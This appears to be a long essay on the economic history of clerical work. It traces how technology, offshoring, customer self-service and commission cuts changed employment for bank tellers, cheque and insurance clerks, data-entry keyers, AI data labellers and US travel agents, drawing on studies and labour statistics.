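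Oks argues that replacing labour involves much more than automating tasks, and the history of bank branches supports this. Cash machines made visits to the bank quicker, but banks still competed by opening branches, which needed tellers. Phones let customers skip the visit. The iPhone is too simple an explanation for the whole decline, given how many jobs were lost during the financial crisis, but it fits the later closures much better than the cash machine does.

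In his 2016 paper, Bessen distinguished automation from changes that make a service obsolete or pass the work to customers, and he studied only automation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operators, whose disappearance was largely due to automation. Telegraph operators disappeared because people stopped needing telegraphs. The decline in tellers since 2010 is more like that of telegraph operators, so it doesn't refute Bessen's claim about partial automation. But it does undermine the use of that claim as a general reassurance, because workers whose service is no longer needed are no better off than workers whose jobs were automated.

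Growing demand for branches protected tellers for more than twenty years. That demand depended on deregulation and on customers having to visit a bank, neither of which had much to do with how many of a teller's tasks a machine could perform. The protection ended while most people were still citing it as good news. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, applied the comparison to AI in August, under a headline that described jobs as "still in an ATM phase".

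## Insurance and cheque-processing clerks: many small jobs joined into one

After a teller accepted a cheque, most of the work on it took place in a back office. Insurance companies had similar offices for policies and claims. In 1986 Hunt and Hunt described finance and insurance as the heaviest employer of clerks in the American economy and, by reputation, the most advanced user of office automation. Many of these clerks did one small step and passed the paper on. Once the paper was on a screen, some employers joined the remaining small jobs into a broader one, while others divided the work more finely than before.

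### A claim on paper and on screen

Insurers had computers by the 1960s, but many people handled a claim before it reached a computer. *Moving Toward a High-Skill Economy* (1987), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, draws on Barbara Baran's study of the industry to follow a workers' compensation claim, for an injury at work, through the process.

An adjuster, who decided what the company owed, verified the loss and filled in an instruction sheet by hand. A supervisor approved the sheet, and a typist turned it into a form for data entry. At the data-processing centre, a clerk pulled the policy to see what it covered and completed another form. When the policy was missing, as it often was, she had to write to another office for a duplicate of the original paperwork. A coder recoded the policy for the computer, and a keypunch operator punched the cards. The computer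 printed the cheques overnight. Clerks still logged each payment by hand, and once a year somebody reconciled their logs with the computer's records.

From the mid-1970s insurers bought on-line systems, in which a person at a terminal could call up the records and settle the claim at once. Some gave the terminals to adjusters and left clerks to screen and sort the incoming claims. Others gave them to clerks, with this result:

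| Step | Older system | On-line system run by clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the claim | Adjuster and supervisor | Clerk, using rules in the software; an adjuster for hard cases |
| Look up the policy | Clerk at the data centre | The same clerk, on screen |
| Prepare the data | Typist, coder and keypunch operator | The same clerk |
| Approve and pay | Supervisor; computer overnight | The same clerk approves a draft payment on screen |
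| Log the payment | Another clerk, by hand | Software |

Clerks with these systems could settle two-thirds or more of all claims without calling an adjuster. The Office of Technology Assessment considered their work more demanding than before, partly because fewer colleagues were checking it. Adjusters received fewer routine claims and more of the difficult ones. But clerks' pay had not changed much.

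This arrangement gave the insurer much of an adjuster's work at a clerk's wage. The clerk needed less knowledge than an adjuster because some of it was now in the software, but she was responsible for the result. Baran also found that the new jobs offered less chance of promotion even as they became more skilled, according to the preface to the National Research Council volume that contains her study. Another contributor, Thierry Noyelle, argued that firms were abandoning promotion from within and hiring workers who already had the skills. Baran expected the least-skilled clerks to lose the most jobs.

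It is less clear how much labour the insurers saved, and any estimate of how many jobs disappeared is less reliable than the account of which ones did. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that productivity had grown enormously under both arrangements, but gave no figures. Hunt and Hunt found no upward trend in productivity across the whole financial sector, despite heavy investment. Claims offices are only one part of that sector, so both statements could be true.

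### Two floors of one bank

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) provide better numbers for a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank in *Upstairs, Downstairs*. They interviewed its managers and clerks from 1998, watched them work, and obtained its staffing and pay records. Cabot had introduced the same technology in two departments in 1994, with opposite effects on the jobs.

The deposit department, downstairs, handled 2.8 million cheques a day. Its main job had been proof machine operator. She took the staples out of a batch of cheques, turned them to face the same way, keyed in each amount and checked the total against the deposit slip. If the two didn't match, she looked for the mistake.

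In 1994 the bank began photographing every cheque as it passed through the sorting machine and using recognition software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of them. The bank adjusted the software to keep total costs down, because a misread amount took a lot of work to correct later, whereas a rejected cheque only needed someone to type in the amount.

Managers split the rest of the operator's job into three, on the advice of the company that sold the equipment. Preparers removed staples. Keyers typed the amounts that the software couldn't read, and passed the worst handwriting to colleagues who worked more slowly and compared the amount in figures with the amount in words. Image balancers tracked down errors in deposits that didn't add up. Most of the old operators moved successfully to image balancing after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced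 colleague.

Upstairs, the exceptions department dealt with the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention, such as those that overdrew an account, those that customers had asked the bank to stop, and large ones whose signatures had to be verified. Each kind of exception had its own clerks, and about 30 people did little but move boxes of cheques around. Most of the clerks were women who had finished high school but not gone to college. A manager recalled that people "checked their brains at the door", and 30% of them left every year.

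The division of work also produced mistakes. A customer who was short of money might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. One large cheque could reach three clerks, one for the stop order, one for the overdraft and one for the signature. Each had to find the same piece of paper in a box, and none saw the whole problem. The customer might pay two fees when only one was due, and the branch had no single person to call about it.

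The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks proposed dividing the work by customer account instead of by type of exception, so that each clerk would handle every problem on her accounts. The bank accepted the plan and gave the clerks 80 hours of training.

Here are the results on the two floors, with pay in 1998 dollars:

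| | Deposits (downstairs) | Exceptions (upstairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | Proof machine operator | Separate clerks for overdrafts, stop orders, signatures and moving cheques |
| Jobs after | Preparer, keyer, image balancer | Exceptions processing clerk |
| Staff before | 67 per million cheques | 650 for 65,000 exceptions a day |
| Staff after | 53 per million cheques | 470 for 65,000 exceptions a day |
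| Hourly pay before | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay after | $9.51 for preparers, $11.00 for balancers, up to $13.50 for keyers | $13.50 on average |

Nobody was laid off on either floor. Downstairs, takeovers of other banks had nearly tripled the number of cheques since 1988, so the staff grew from 67 to 148 even though each cheque took less work. Upstairs, 180 positions disappeared, but 30% of the 650 clerks left each year, so about 195 people would have gone in a single year anyway.

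Figures from Autor and colleagues suggest that pay upstairs rose by 27%, but this is probably too high. The earlier average, $10.64, covers only the four-fifths of staff in the lower job classification, while the later one, $13.50, covers the whole department. Still, most clerks moved up a pay grade after training, and the top of one common grade rose from about $26,000 a year to $37,000.

Recruitment changed too. Managers could teach people to use the computers, but found it harder to teach them to see how one exception led to another. They began asking applicants about problems they had solved. This favoured college graduates or, in the version of the study written for the Boston Fed, people with at least some college education. Nearly all the lost positions had belonged to high school graduates. The clerks who stayed got better jobs, but women like them had less chance of being hired.

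### Why the same images split one job and joined others

A paper cheque can be in only one place, so passing it between clerks takes time. Autor and colleagues suspect that this was why the proof machine operator's job had been so broad, since it made sense for her to do all the work on a batch while she had it. With images, passing a cheque on took almost no time, so the bank could give each step to whoever did it best or most cheaply.

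That argument for narrow jobs is weaker upstairs, because exceptions on the same account affect one another. A clerk who has just seen a stop order knows that an overdraft charge on the same cheque may be wrong, whereas taking out a staple doesn't help anyone find an error in a deposit. Economists call tasks complementary when doing one makes a person better at another, and firms have reason to put such tasks in the same job.

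An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose finding a paper cheque takes four minutes, dealing with each exception takes two minutes, and one cheque has three exceptions.

| | Three specialised clerks | One clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Paper cheques | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Images, with no searching | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

When records are on paper, joining the jobs saves a lot of time because one clerk searches once instead of three times. It saves no time with images, but one clerk still makes fewer mistakes because she sees the whole account.

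Cabot reorganised the exceptions department before the images were ready, and the staff fell from 650 to 530. Imaging then reduced it to 470. Autor and colleagues therefore credit reorganisation with two-thirds of the gain and technology with one-third. In the example above, whose numbers were chosen to match, reorganising first accounts for eight of the twelve minutes saved. If the images had come first, they would have saved all twelve. The real department is more complicated, but the split between reorganisation and technology must depend partly on which came first.

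Managers had some choice about how to divide the work. Other banks that bought imaging kept their exceptions clerks specialised. Cabot could have joined the jobs years earlier, but its managers said they had been busy absorbing other banks. Insurers had similar freedom. *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work*, by Eileen Appelbaum and Peter Albin, used four case studies to show that some insurers were breaking work into closely controlled steps, while others were combining tasks and letting employees make more decisions. Managers had less choice downstairs at Cabot, because regulations required banks to return the paper cheques.

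### Did computers make clerks less skilled?

Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers tend to break skilled jobs into simpler ones because it saves money. If one person does both the hard and the easy parts of a job, the employer has to pay the higher rate all day. Dividing the job lets the employer hire lower-paid people for the easy parts. Braverman thought offices were following factories in this, and that clerks, once close to management, were becoming machine operators who carried out steps somebody else had planned.

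Feminist scholars connected this argument with the fact that most clerks were by then women. Davies, in *Woman's Place*, and Evelyn Glenn and Roslyn Feldberg, in separate work, studied how large firms had applied Taylorism to the office. Taylorism, named after the engineer Frederick Taylor, meant breaking work into small steps and closely monitoring how people did them. As clerical jobs lost their responsibility and prospects, employers could more easily give them to women, who had few better choices. Davies also pointed to other causes: the growing number of women looking for work, employers' wish for cheap labour, and changing ideas about what women should do.

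Samuel Cohn, in *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing* (1985), doubted that office work had lost much skill. Victorian offices depended on copyists, temporary workers paid by the piece to write out letters and address receipts, as well as on clerks who were training to be managers. The usual story compares the modern typist with the trainee managers and leaves out the copyists. The word "clerk" also covered people who would now be called accountants or managers, so some of the apparent loss of skill is only a change of title.

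Cohn also cited interviews by Michael Piore and Peter Doeringer with engineers who designed new production systems. The engineers wanted to reduce the total number of workers and cared so little about skill that their calculations used a single salary for everyone. If machines remove the simplest jobs first, the average skill of the remaining workers rises.

Cohn's own evidence came from pay in Britain, where the real pay of office staff on the Great Western Railway more than doubled between 1870 and 1933. This is good evidence against a general collapse in clerks' status, but weaker evidence about skill, because pay also rises when workers are scarce. Cohn acknowledged this and mentioned figures suggesting some loss of skill after the Second World War. His data also end before computers, so they can't show how computers affected clerical work.

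Cabot's deposit department fits Braverman's argument best. Managers divided a varied job, paid the people who removed staples about 5% less than the old operators, and used computers to measure the keyers' speed. Even there, average pay across the three new jobs would have been about $10.27 an hour without any bonuses for the keyers, slightly more than before. The bank saved money by employing fewer people per cheque, as Piore and Doeringer would have expected.

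The exceptions department is hard to reconcile with Braverman's prediction, because its jobs had been narrow for decades under the paper system and became broader when the bank computerised. A defender of Braverman could reply that managers had removed the skill long before, and that Cabot only gave some of it back. That may be true, but it would mean that the computer did not remove the skill.

The insurance clerks don't fit either side well, because their work became more skilled while their pay stayed about the same. The feminist studies are more helpful than Braverman because they explain why employers might not have to pay women more for harder work. But women already made up 60% of insurance adjusters and examiners in 1980, so the clerks' sex can't fully explain their lower pay. These workplaces support Cohn's view that technology has no consistent effect on skill more than they support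 a general theory of decline.

### Fewer cheques, fewer hands on a claim

By the early 2020s Americans were writing roughly a quarter as many cheques as in 2000, as people switched to cards and electronic payments. Around 2000 the Federal Reserve had expected the number to grow by 1% a year for 15 years. Autor and colleagues correctly expected that clerks who packaged cheques for return would lose their jobs if the law let banks exchange images instead of paper. Congress changed the law in 2003. Customers who deposit cheques by phone now take the picture themselves, so preparers no longer have to remove staples from those cheques.

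An exceptions clerk who now handles every problem on an account is harder to replace with software than a clerk who only compares signatures, but she too has less work as customers write fewer cheques.

Insurance clerks have had steadier work than cheque-processing clerks, because the switch to electronic payment did not remove the need to process insurance claims. In the early 2020s the United States still had more than 200,000 insurance claims and policy clerks. The government's description of *Insurance Policy Processing Clerks* puts applications, changes, cancellations and reinstatements in a single occupation. It also lists "administrative underwriter" as a job title, which suggests that some clerks have continued to take on work from more senior staff.

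Insurers are now trying to settle more claims without a clerk, which the industry calls straight-through or "touchless" processing. Software reads the documents, checks the claim against the policy and authorises the payment. FF News, a trade publication, says the industry is moving in this direction and names companies such as Genpact as backers. These companies sell automation, so their enthusiasm is not evidence of how many claims are settled this way.

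Small improvements in such software can greatly reduce the work left for the people who handle exceptions. If the software settles 67 claims in every 100, people deal with 33. If it settles 90, they deal with 10, and their work falls by about 70% unless the remaining claims take longer, as they often will because the software settles the easy ones first. But the insurance clerks of the 1980s gained their broader jobs by handling claims that the software could mostly decide, and these are the easiest claims to automate fully.

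In December 2025 finance and insurance firms had fewer vacancies than in any month of the previous ten years, according to a labour-market study reported in Insurance Business' *AI is coming for insurance professionals*. This figure includes banks, and vacancies also depend on the economy and on how many people leave, so it doesn't show that software was replacing claims clerks. Reynolds and Brown (2021) describe a multinational insurer that was helping some of its workers learn new skills as it changed its technology, but such training doesn't by itself create clerical posts.

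Neither insurers nor banks have gone back to employing people only to code policies, log payments or carry boxes of cheques. Cabot created a new narrow job, keying the amounts that its software couldn't read, but the bank needed fewer keyers per million cheques as the software improved, and it could send the images to keyers anywhere. Some insurance work has moved from insurers to agencies. In Rough Notes' *Customer Service Focus* column, a 40-year veteran of the industry blames automation for this shift and complains that agency staff must learn a different computer system for each insurer. People at the agencies are still paid to do this work, but as part of a customer-service job.

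## Data-entry keyers: work sent abroad, automated and replaced by new keying work

The keyers at Cabot Bank, who typed the cheque amounts that software couldn't read, belonged to a much larger occupation. Data-entry keyers type information from paper or an image into a computer. Employers need them only when the information is in a form the computer can't use. Better software can remove that need, and so can asking people to enter the information themselves. But the job lasted longer than typing did, and in the 1990s the US Postal Service hired tens of thousands of new keyers.

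### From punched cards to screens

Data entry began as keypunching, which is older than the computer. The operator read a form and typed it on a machine that punched each character into a card as a pattern of holes. A second operator often typed the same data again to catch mistakes. Tabulating machines sorted and counted the cards, and early computers read them too, so computers at first created more work for keypunch operators. But computers reduced the work for tabulating machine operators, whose number fell from 27,000 in 1960 to 3,300 in 1980, according to Hunt and Hunt.

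Keyers later worked at screens instead of card punches, and the job title changed. The census figures below are from Hunt and Hunt, and the rest are from two Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys. The latest count from employers is in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Year | Census | Household survey, full-time employees | Employers' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 290,000 | | |
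| 1980 | 382,000 | | |
| 2000 | | 514,000 | |
| 2002 | | 435,000 | 377,000 |
| 2009 | | 282,000 | |
| 2021 | | 195,000 | 147,000 |
| 2025 | | 180,000 | 127,000 |

The household survey count of keyers is higher than the count from employers, even though the household figures used here leave out part-timers. Some people who key data all day probably give that as their occupation while their employers class them as general clerks. The early figures are uncertain too, since the household survey of the time counted only 271,000 keypunch operators in 1980. Still, there were probably at least as many keyers in 2000 as in 1980, whereas about three-quarters of typists' jobs had disappeared by then.

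Since 2000 the number of full-time keyers has fallen by 65%. It fell fastest before 2010, and about 100,000 jobs were lost between 2007 and 2009, during the recession. Those jobs did not return when the economy recovered. The household survey figure has changed little since 2020, but the employers' survey shows a further fall of 14% between 2021 and 2025.

The number of women working full-time as data-entry keyers fell from 420,000 in 2000 to 127,000 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and women's share of these jobs fell from 82% to 71%. Black women had relied on keying more than on some other clerical work. In 1980 they made up 16% of the women in data entry but 7% of female bank tellers.

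Median pay for the remaining keyers rose from $10.77 an hour in 2002 to $19.88 in 2025, only slightly faster than prices, so they did not gain the way bookkeeping clerks did. Autor and Thompson's account of expertise would predict roughly this, because a keyer has few difficult tasks left to concentrate on once software does the easy ones.

### Typing it only once

Much of a keyer's work was re-entering details that a customer had already written on a form or a clerk had already typed. Employers could remove this step by having the customer or clerk enter the details directly into a computer. Insurance clerks in the 1980s who settled claims at a terminal entered the data themselves, so no keypunch operator was needed. Shop assistants likewise recorded sales by scanning barcodes, and customers entered their own orders and applications on websites.

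This transfer to users takes less of their time than the transfer of typing did, because a customer who fills in a web form would have had to fill in a paper one anyway. Entry at the source therefore did away with much keying outright. Nobody appears to have measured how many jobs it eliminated compared with offshoring or character recognition. The rapid fall after 2000 fits the spread of web forms, but employers were also sending work abroad and buying better scanning software then.

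### Airline tickets in Barbados

Keying was one of the easiest clerical jobs to move abroad. A keyer didn't need to meet customers or know much about the business, and her employer could measure her speed and accuracy from another country. The main attraction was lower wages. The journalist Andrew Bibby cites a report for an international trade union organisation that compared data-entry pay in the United States and eight Caribbean countries. American keyers typically earned $7 to $8 an hour, while keyers in Barbados earned $2.00 to $2.88 and those in Grenada earned $1.26 to $2.10. Other work went to the Philippines, including the computerised catalogue of France's new national library.

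In *High Tech and High Heels in the Global Economy*, the anthropologist Carla Freeman (2000) studied the women who did this work in Barbados. At a company she calls Data Air, a hundred women keyed more than 300,000 ticket stubs from one airline's 2,000 daily flights. On the floor below, another hundred entered medical claims for a large American insurer. The company had nearly a thousand workers, almost all of them women.

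The women worked eight-hour shifts in a large, cold, air-conditioned room, many of them listening to music on headphones. Supervisors watched them, and the computers recorded their speed and accuracy throughout the day. Critics called such places electronic sweatshops. Freeman found that the work was monotonous and closely controlled, much like a factory job, but that the women took pride in it. They worked in an office and wore skirt suits and high heels, whereas their mothers and grandmothers had worked in cane fields and other people's kitchens.

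The clothes were a burden as well as a pleasure. Company dress codes and pressure from colleagues made them necessary, and many women took on extra work in the evenings and at weekends, partly to pay for them. Some made clothes or travelled overseas to buy them. Freeman thinks the women had no union, in a country with a strong union tradition, partly because they saw themselves as professionals. Another possible reason, given the wage figures, is that an employer facing higher pay in Barbados could move to Grenada.

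Offshoring on this scale can't have reduced American employment much before 2000. Data Air's thousand workers equalled about 0.2% of full-time American keyers that year. Many other companies sent keying abroad, but the number of keyers at home was still high. Offshoring may have contributed more to the later decline, though American job counts don't show where lost work went. The work wasn't secure in Barbados either, because airlines have since replaced paper tickets with electronic ones, which leave no stubs to key.

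### Fifty-five centres for bad handwriting

In the late 1980s the US Postal Service wanted a barcode on almost every letter, because its automatic sorting machines couldn't handle letters without one. Optical character readers could read an address and print the barcode, but in the 1990s they succeeded with fewer than half of addresses. The Postal Service decided to have people read the rest on a screen.

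When a machine failed to read an address, it sent a picture of the envelope over telephone lines to a Postal Service remote encoding center. A keyer there typed enough of the address for a computer to work out the barcode, which the sorting plant then printed on the letter. From 1995 a second computer tried to read each picture before a keyer saw it, using similar software but spending longer on each one. If it recognised only part of the address, the keyer still had less to type.

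The Postal Service meant the centres to be temporary, and in 1991 it decided to have contractors run them. According to GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, the Postal Service expected contracting to save $4.3 billion over 15 years compared with using its own employees on their existing pay scale. Its other reasons were that the keyers wouldn't touch the mail, many could work part-time, and better machines would eventually make them unnecessary. Two postal unions objected, and in 1993 an arbitrator ruled that the Postal Service had to offer the jobs to its existing employees first. The Postal Service then agreed with the clerks' union to employ all the keyers itself.

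The agreement limited the cost by dividing the keyers into two groups. "Transitional" employees, who could do up to 70% of the work, earned $9.74 an hour with some paid leave but few other benefits. Career employees started at $11.44 and also received health insurance, sick leave and a pension. GAO calculated that keying a thousand addresses cost $28.18 in the postal centres and $26.61 at the contractors'. It expected this 6% difference to reach 14% as the share of career employees rose.

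Postal keyers handled 729 images an hour on average, slightly fewer than the contractors' 756. The Postal Service expected at least 650 from both. It paid contractors a bonus for exceeding that speed and fined them for falling below 640, while its own keyers had neither.

These keyers earned several times what Bibby reports for keyers in Barbados. The Postal Service had already shown that it could send the images to a distant office, so technology alone did not determine where the work was done. The Postal Service was a public employer with strong unions, and it kept the jobs in the United States and paid more than it had to.

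The first centre with postal staff opened in Salt Lake City in April 1994. By November 1995 the centres had about 14,600 transitional employees, according to GAO's *Postal Employment and Barcoding*, and the Postal Service no longer had a date for ending the work. It planned up to 75 centres to process 23 billion images a year. At 750 images an hour, that is about 31 million hours of keying, or at least 17,000 full-time jobs. The union argued that the centres had become a permanent part of the postal system, so contractors should not do the work.

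By 1997 there were 55 centres. Keyers processed 19 billion images that year, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine, reports about 32,000 keyers at one time. If all of them worked in 1997, each would have needed only about 15 hours a week to key those images at the usual speed. Many probably worked part-time, and the 32,000 may also include people who stayed only briefly.

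Two years later, in March 1999, the postmaster general announced internally that nine centres would close because better software had reduced the amount of keying needed. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) credits the improvements to the State University of New York at Buffalo and two companies, Lockheed Martin and Parascript. The centre in Hayward, California, closed that September, and the one in Knoxville, Tennessee, closed in November. By then the Postal Service had announced a second round of closures.

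According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Phase I Remote Encoding Center Consolidation* (2000), the Postal Service agreed special terms with the union for career keyers. It promised transitional employees only that it would consider them for other temporary jobs at nearby facilities or at another centre. Managers could apply for vacancies anywhere in the country, but had to leave if they didn't find one in time.

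Five more centres closed in 2002, and in 2013 the centre in Wichita, Kansas, became the 54th to close. Its manager said the Postal Service had opened the centres "with the knowledge that new technology would eventually eliminate the need for them". That was the plan in 1991, but not in 1995, four years before the closures began.

### The last centre

The Salt Lake City postal centre was the first to open and is the only one left. It was supposed to last ten years. It took over difficult work, such as change-of-address forms, from the other centres as they closed, and it was still hiring in 2016. By then, software could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of parcels, so the growth of parcel deliveries may have helped keep the centre busy.

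An experienced keyer there described the job in USPS's *On the Job*. Each keyer processes about 900 images an hour, using some 7,150 keystrokes, or about eight per image. In the weeks before Christmas 2015, many worked 12 hours a day, six days a week.

| Year | Centres | Keyers or staff | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | about 32,000 at one time | 19 billion a year |
| 2015 | 1 | over 1,600 | 2 billion a year |
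| 2024 | 1 | over 730 | 2.3 million a day, or about 840 million a year |

The 2024 figures come from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), which attributes the closures to better software and a large decline in handwritten letters. The number of images has fallen by about 96% since 1997.

The Postal Service hired keyers to read the addresses its machines couldn't, and let most of the keyers go once the machines could. As with insurance claims, a small improvement in the software can remove much of the remaining work. If the software reads 99% of addresses instead of 98%, people have half as many left to read. But the last few addresses can keep some people employed for a long time, since somebody has to read them for the letters to arrive. The 1991 forecast was right that the work was temporary for most keyers, but some of the jobs have lasted more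 than thirty years.

### Is data labelling the same job?

AI companies pay people to do work that resembles keying. Data labellers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, type out recorded speech or choose the better of two answers from a chatbot. Developers use the results to train and test their models. Some labelling tasks, such as typing the words in a scanned form, are the same work that data-entry keyers do.

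A postal keyer's answer, however, helped deliver only one letter, whereas a developer uses a labeller's answers to train a model to handle similar cases without her. The same keystrokes could serve both purposes, since a picture of a scrawled address paired with the address a keyer typed is a labelled example. Other labelling has no equivalent in data entry, because an address has a right answer while people may reasonably disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better.

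Labelling companies have followed the data-entry firms to countries with low wages, including the Philippines, and also use workers in Kenya and India. Many labellers work at home through an online platform instead of in an office like Data Air's. Pay varies far more than it did among keyers, because the work ranges from tasks almost anyone can do to questions that developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to answer.

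Labellers' jobs are often less secure than the postal keyers' were. Many labellers are independent contractors with no guaranteed hours, and their work can stop when the developer has enough labelled examples. Even transitional postal employees had paid leave and a union that negotiated for them.

It is hard to tell how far labelling has replaced the lost keying jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers covers roughly 830 occupations but has no separate category for data labellers, and it leaves out the self-employed. Labelling would have to provide about 250,000 American jobs to make up for the fall in data-entry keyers since 2002. Even if it did, many of those jobs would suit graduates better than former keyers.

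Labelling may also last longer than postal keying did. The Postal Service needed keyers mainly for one problem, and needed fewer of them as software got better at it. AI developers can move on to harder problems once a model handles the easy ones, so they may need more labelling overall even as particular kinds disappear. This is little help to labellers whose own task has disappeared, because drawing boxes around pedestrians doesn't qualify them to judge a legal argument.

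## Travel agents: customers book for themselves

Web forms left data-entry keyers with less typing, because customers entered their own details. Booking websites let customers do nearly everything a travel agent did for a simple trip. US travel agencies lost just over half their jobs between 1997 and 2010. Airlines had begun cutting agents' pay in 1995, a year before they took bookings on their own websites, though people usually blame the internet for the job losses.

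### The agent's terminal

By the late 1960s airline staff used computer reservation systems, such as American Airlines' Sabre, but travel agents still had to telephone the airline to book a seat. From the mid-1970s airlines also put the systems in travel agencies, according to GAO's *Airline Ticketing* (2003). An agent could then look up many airlines' schedules, fares and available seats on one screen and book immediately. Travellers couldn't use these systems, so they had to telephone each airline or go to an agent.

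When a traveller booked through an agent, the airline paid both the reservation system and the agent. The system charged a fee for each flight, so at $4 a flight, a return trip with a connection each way cost the airline about $16. The agent kept a commission, which by the early 1990s was 10% of the fare, and airlines also paid bonuses, called overrides, to agencies that sold enough of their tickets. The traveller paid only the fare, with no separate charge for the agent's help.

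Travel agents' advice wasn't always neutral, because airlines that owned the reservation systems agents used displayed their own flights more favourably than their competitors' until federal rules stopped them in 1984. But an agent could point out a competitor's cheaper flight, which gave airlines another reason to deal with passengers directly.

### The commission cuts

*The Travel Agency System Today* (2002) lists the cuts in order. It is a chapter in the final report of the National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry, which Congress had asked to find out whether agents' finances were declining. The table applies the rules for domestic flights to two invented round-trip tickets.

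| From | Standard commission | On a $300 ticket | On a $600 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 10% | $30 | $60 |
| February 1995 | 10%, up to $50 | $30 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, up to $50 | $24 | $48 |
| October 1999 | 5%, up to $50 | $15 | $30 |
| August 2001 | 5%, up to $20 | $15 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

Delta announced the first commission cut. Agents could have sent their clients to other airlines, but Delta lost no agency business. TWA went back to paying the full commission after settling an antitrust case, but its sales did not increase. After that, airlines had little reason to stop cutting commissions.

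Agents began charging their clients instead. Fewer than 3% charged fees before 1995. By 1999 about 40% of agencies did, typically $10 to $50 a ticket, according to GAO's *Sale of Airline Tickets*. The commission expected the share to reach 95% in 2002. The fees made booking through an agent more expensive than booking directly with the airline, which charged no fee. A consultant to the commission found that clients would mostly accept fees of up to $25 but feared that leisure travellers would resist paying $40.

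### Tickets on the web

Airlines began selling tickets on their own websites in 1996, though at first the largest online agencies, Expedia and Travelocity, had better sites. Electronic tickets, introduced in 1995, made online sales practical because airlines no longer had to post a paper ticket or hand it over at the airport.

Airlines gave extra frequent-flyer miles and special "web fares" to customers who booked online. Agents often couldn't get these fares, and they told the commission that the fares could be hundreds of dollars lower than the ones on their screens. The commission concluded that savings on booking fees couldn't justify such large differences and that the airlines were using the lower fares to draw customers away from agents.

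Online sales saved airlines money. In 1999 a booking through a traditional agent cost an airline $45.93 on average, compared with $23.40 on its own website. By 2002, after most of the commission cuts, these costs had fallen to $30.66 and $11.75. Over the same three years, traditional agents' share of tickets fell from 67% to 46%, while the online share rose from 7% to 30%. Airlines' telephone sales stayed at about a quarter of tickets, so nearly all the growth in online booking replaced bookings through agents.

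### Commissions or the internet?

Travel agency employment grew despite the early commission cuts, from 179,600 jobs in 1995 to 190,700 in 1999. People were travelling more, so agents' total commissions rose until 1997, when they reached $6.64 billion. Some owners still left the business, and the number of agencies fell slowly from its 1994 peak of 23,937.

The later cuts cost agents much more. Their air ticket sales reached a record $83.5 billion in 2000, but they earned only $4.8 billion in commissions. At the old rate of 10%, they would have earned about $8.4 billion. Online booking can't directly explain this loss, because agencies were still selling more tickets each year. However, the sales total probably includes online agencies.

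In 2001 agencies' sales fell 16% and their commission income fell 25%, so lost sales now reduced that income more than lower commission rates did. The country was in recession, and the September 11 attacks kept people from flying. Between 2000 and 2002 the industry lost 41,000 jobs. Airlines abolished standard commissions and online booking spread rapidly in the same two years, so nobody can say exactly how many of the losses each of these caused.

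After 2002, airlines had no standard domestic commissions left to cut, and travel recovered. Agencies still lost another 24,000 jobs by 2007, while their inflation-adjusted output rose by about 80%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output* series. Online booking explains this part of the decline better than commission cuts or weak travel demand.

The two causes also reinforced each other. Commission cuts forced agents to charge fees, which encouraged their clients to book online, and online sales made it safer for airlines to stop paying agents. If the airlines had kept paying commissions, agents would have remained free to the traveller and might have kept many more customers. Without booking websites, many travellers would have had to pay the agents' fees or telephone the airlines. The cuts probably explain why the decline began when it did, and the internet probably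 explains why the jobs did not come back when travel recovered.

Small agencies suffered most. Total sales at those selling less than $2 million of air travel a year fell by 32% between 1995 and the early 2000s, while sales at the very largest almost doubled. Large agencies still received overrides, and the companies running the reservation systems competed for their business. The average amount each of these companies paid to agencies rose from $22 million in 1995 to $233 million in 2002.

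### Jobs since 1997

The longest series comes from the travel agency figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*. These include the self-employed, but also agencies' managers, programmers and other staff. The counts of travel agents themselves come from the Bureau's surveys of employers, published in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* and the editions for 2011 and 2023. The last column, from the Bureau's household survey, covers only women working full-time for an employer.

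| Year | All jobs in travel agencies | Travel agents, employers' survey | Women travel agents, full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 191,600 | | |
| 2000 | 185,200 | | 79,000 |
| 2003 | 132,900 | 103,800 | 50,000 |
| 2010 | 92,600 | | 39,000 |
| 2011 | 97,300 | 67,500 | 38,000 |
| 2019 | 107,000 | | 44,000 |
| 2021 | 68,900 | | 23,000 |
| 2023 | 98,500 | 58,300 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 93,800 | | 48,000 |

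Agencies regained some jobs in the 2010s before the pandemic. Their employment then fell 36% between 2019 and 2021, mostly in 2020. By 2023 they had recovered more than three-quarters of the lost jobs, but employment has slipped since. In 2025 it was 12% below its 2019 level and half its 1997 level.

The household survey suggests a fuller recovery, with more women working full-time as travel agents in 2025 than in 2019. But its figures are erratic for such a small occupation, jumping from 39,000 in 2006 to 60,000 in 2007 and falling back to 45,000 in 2008. Even if the recent rise is real, the 2025 figure was still 39% lower than in 2000.

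Weak demand doesn't explain the missing jobs. The industry's output in 2022 was about 6% higher than in 2019, with 22% fewer jobs.

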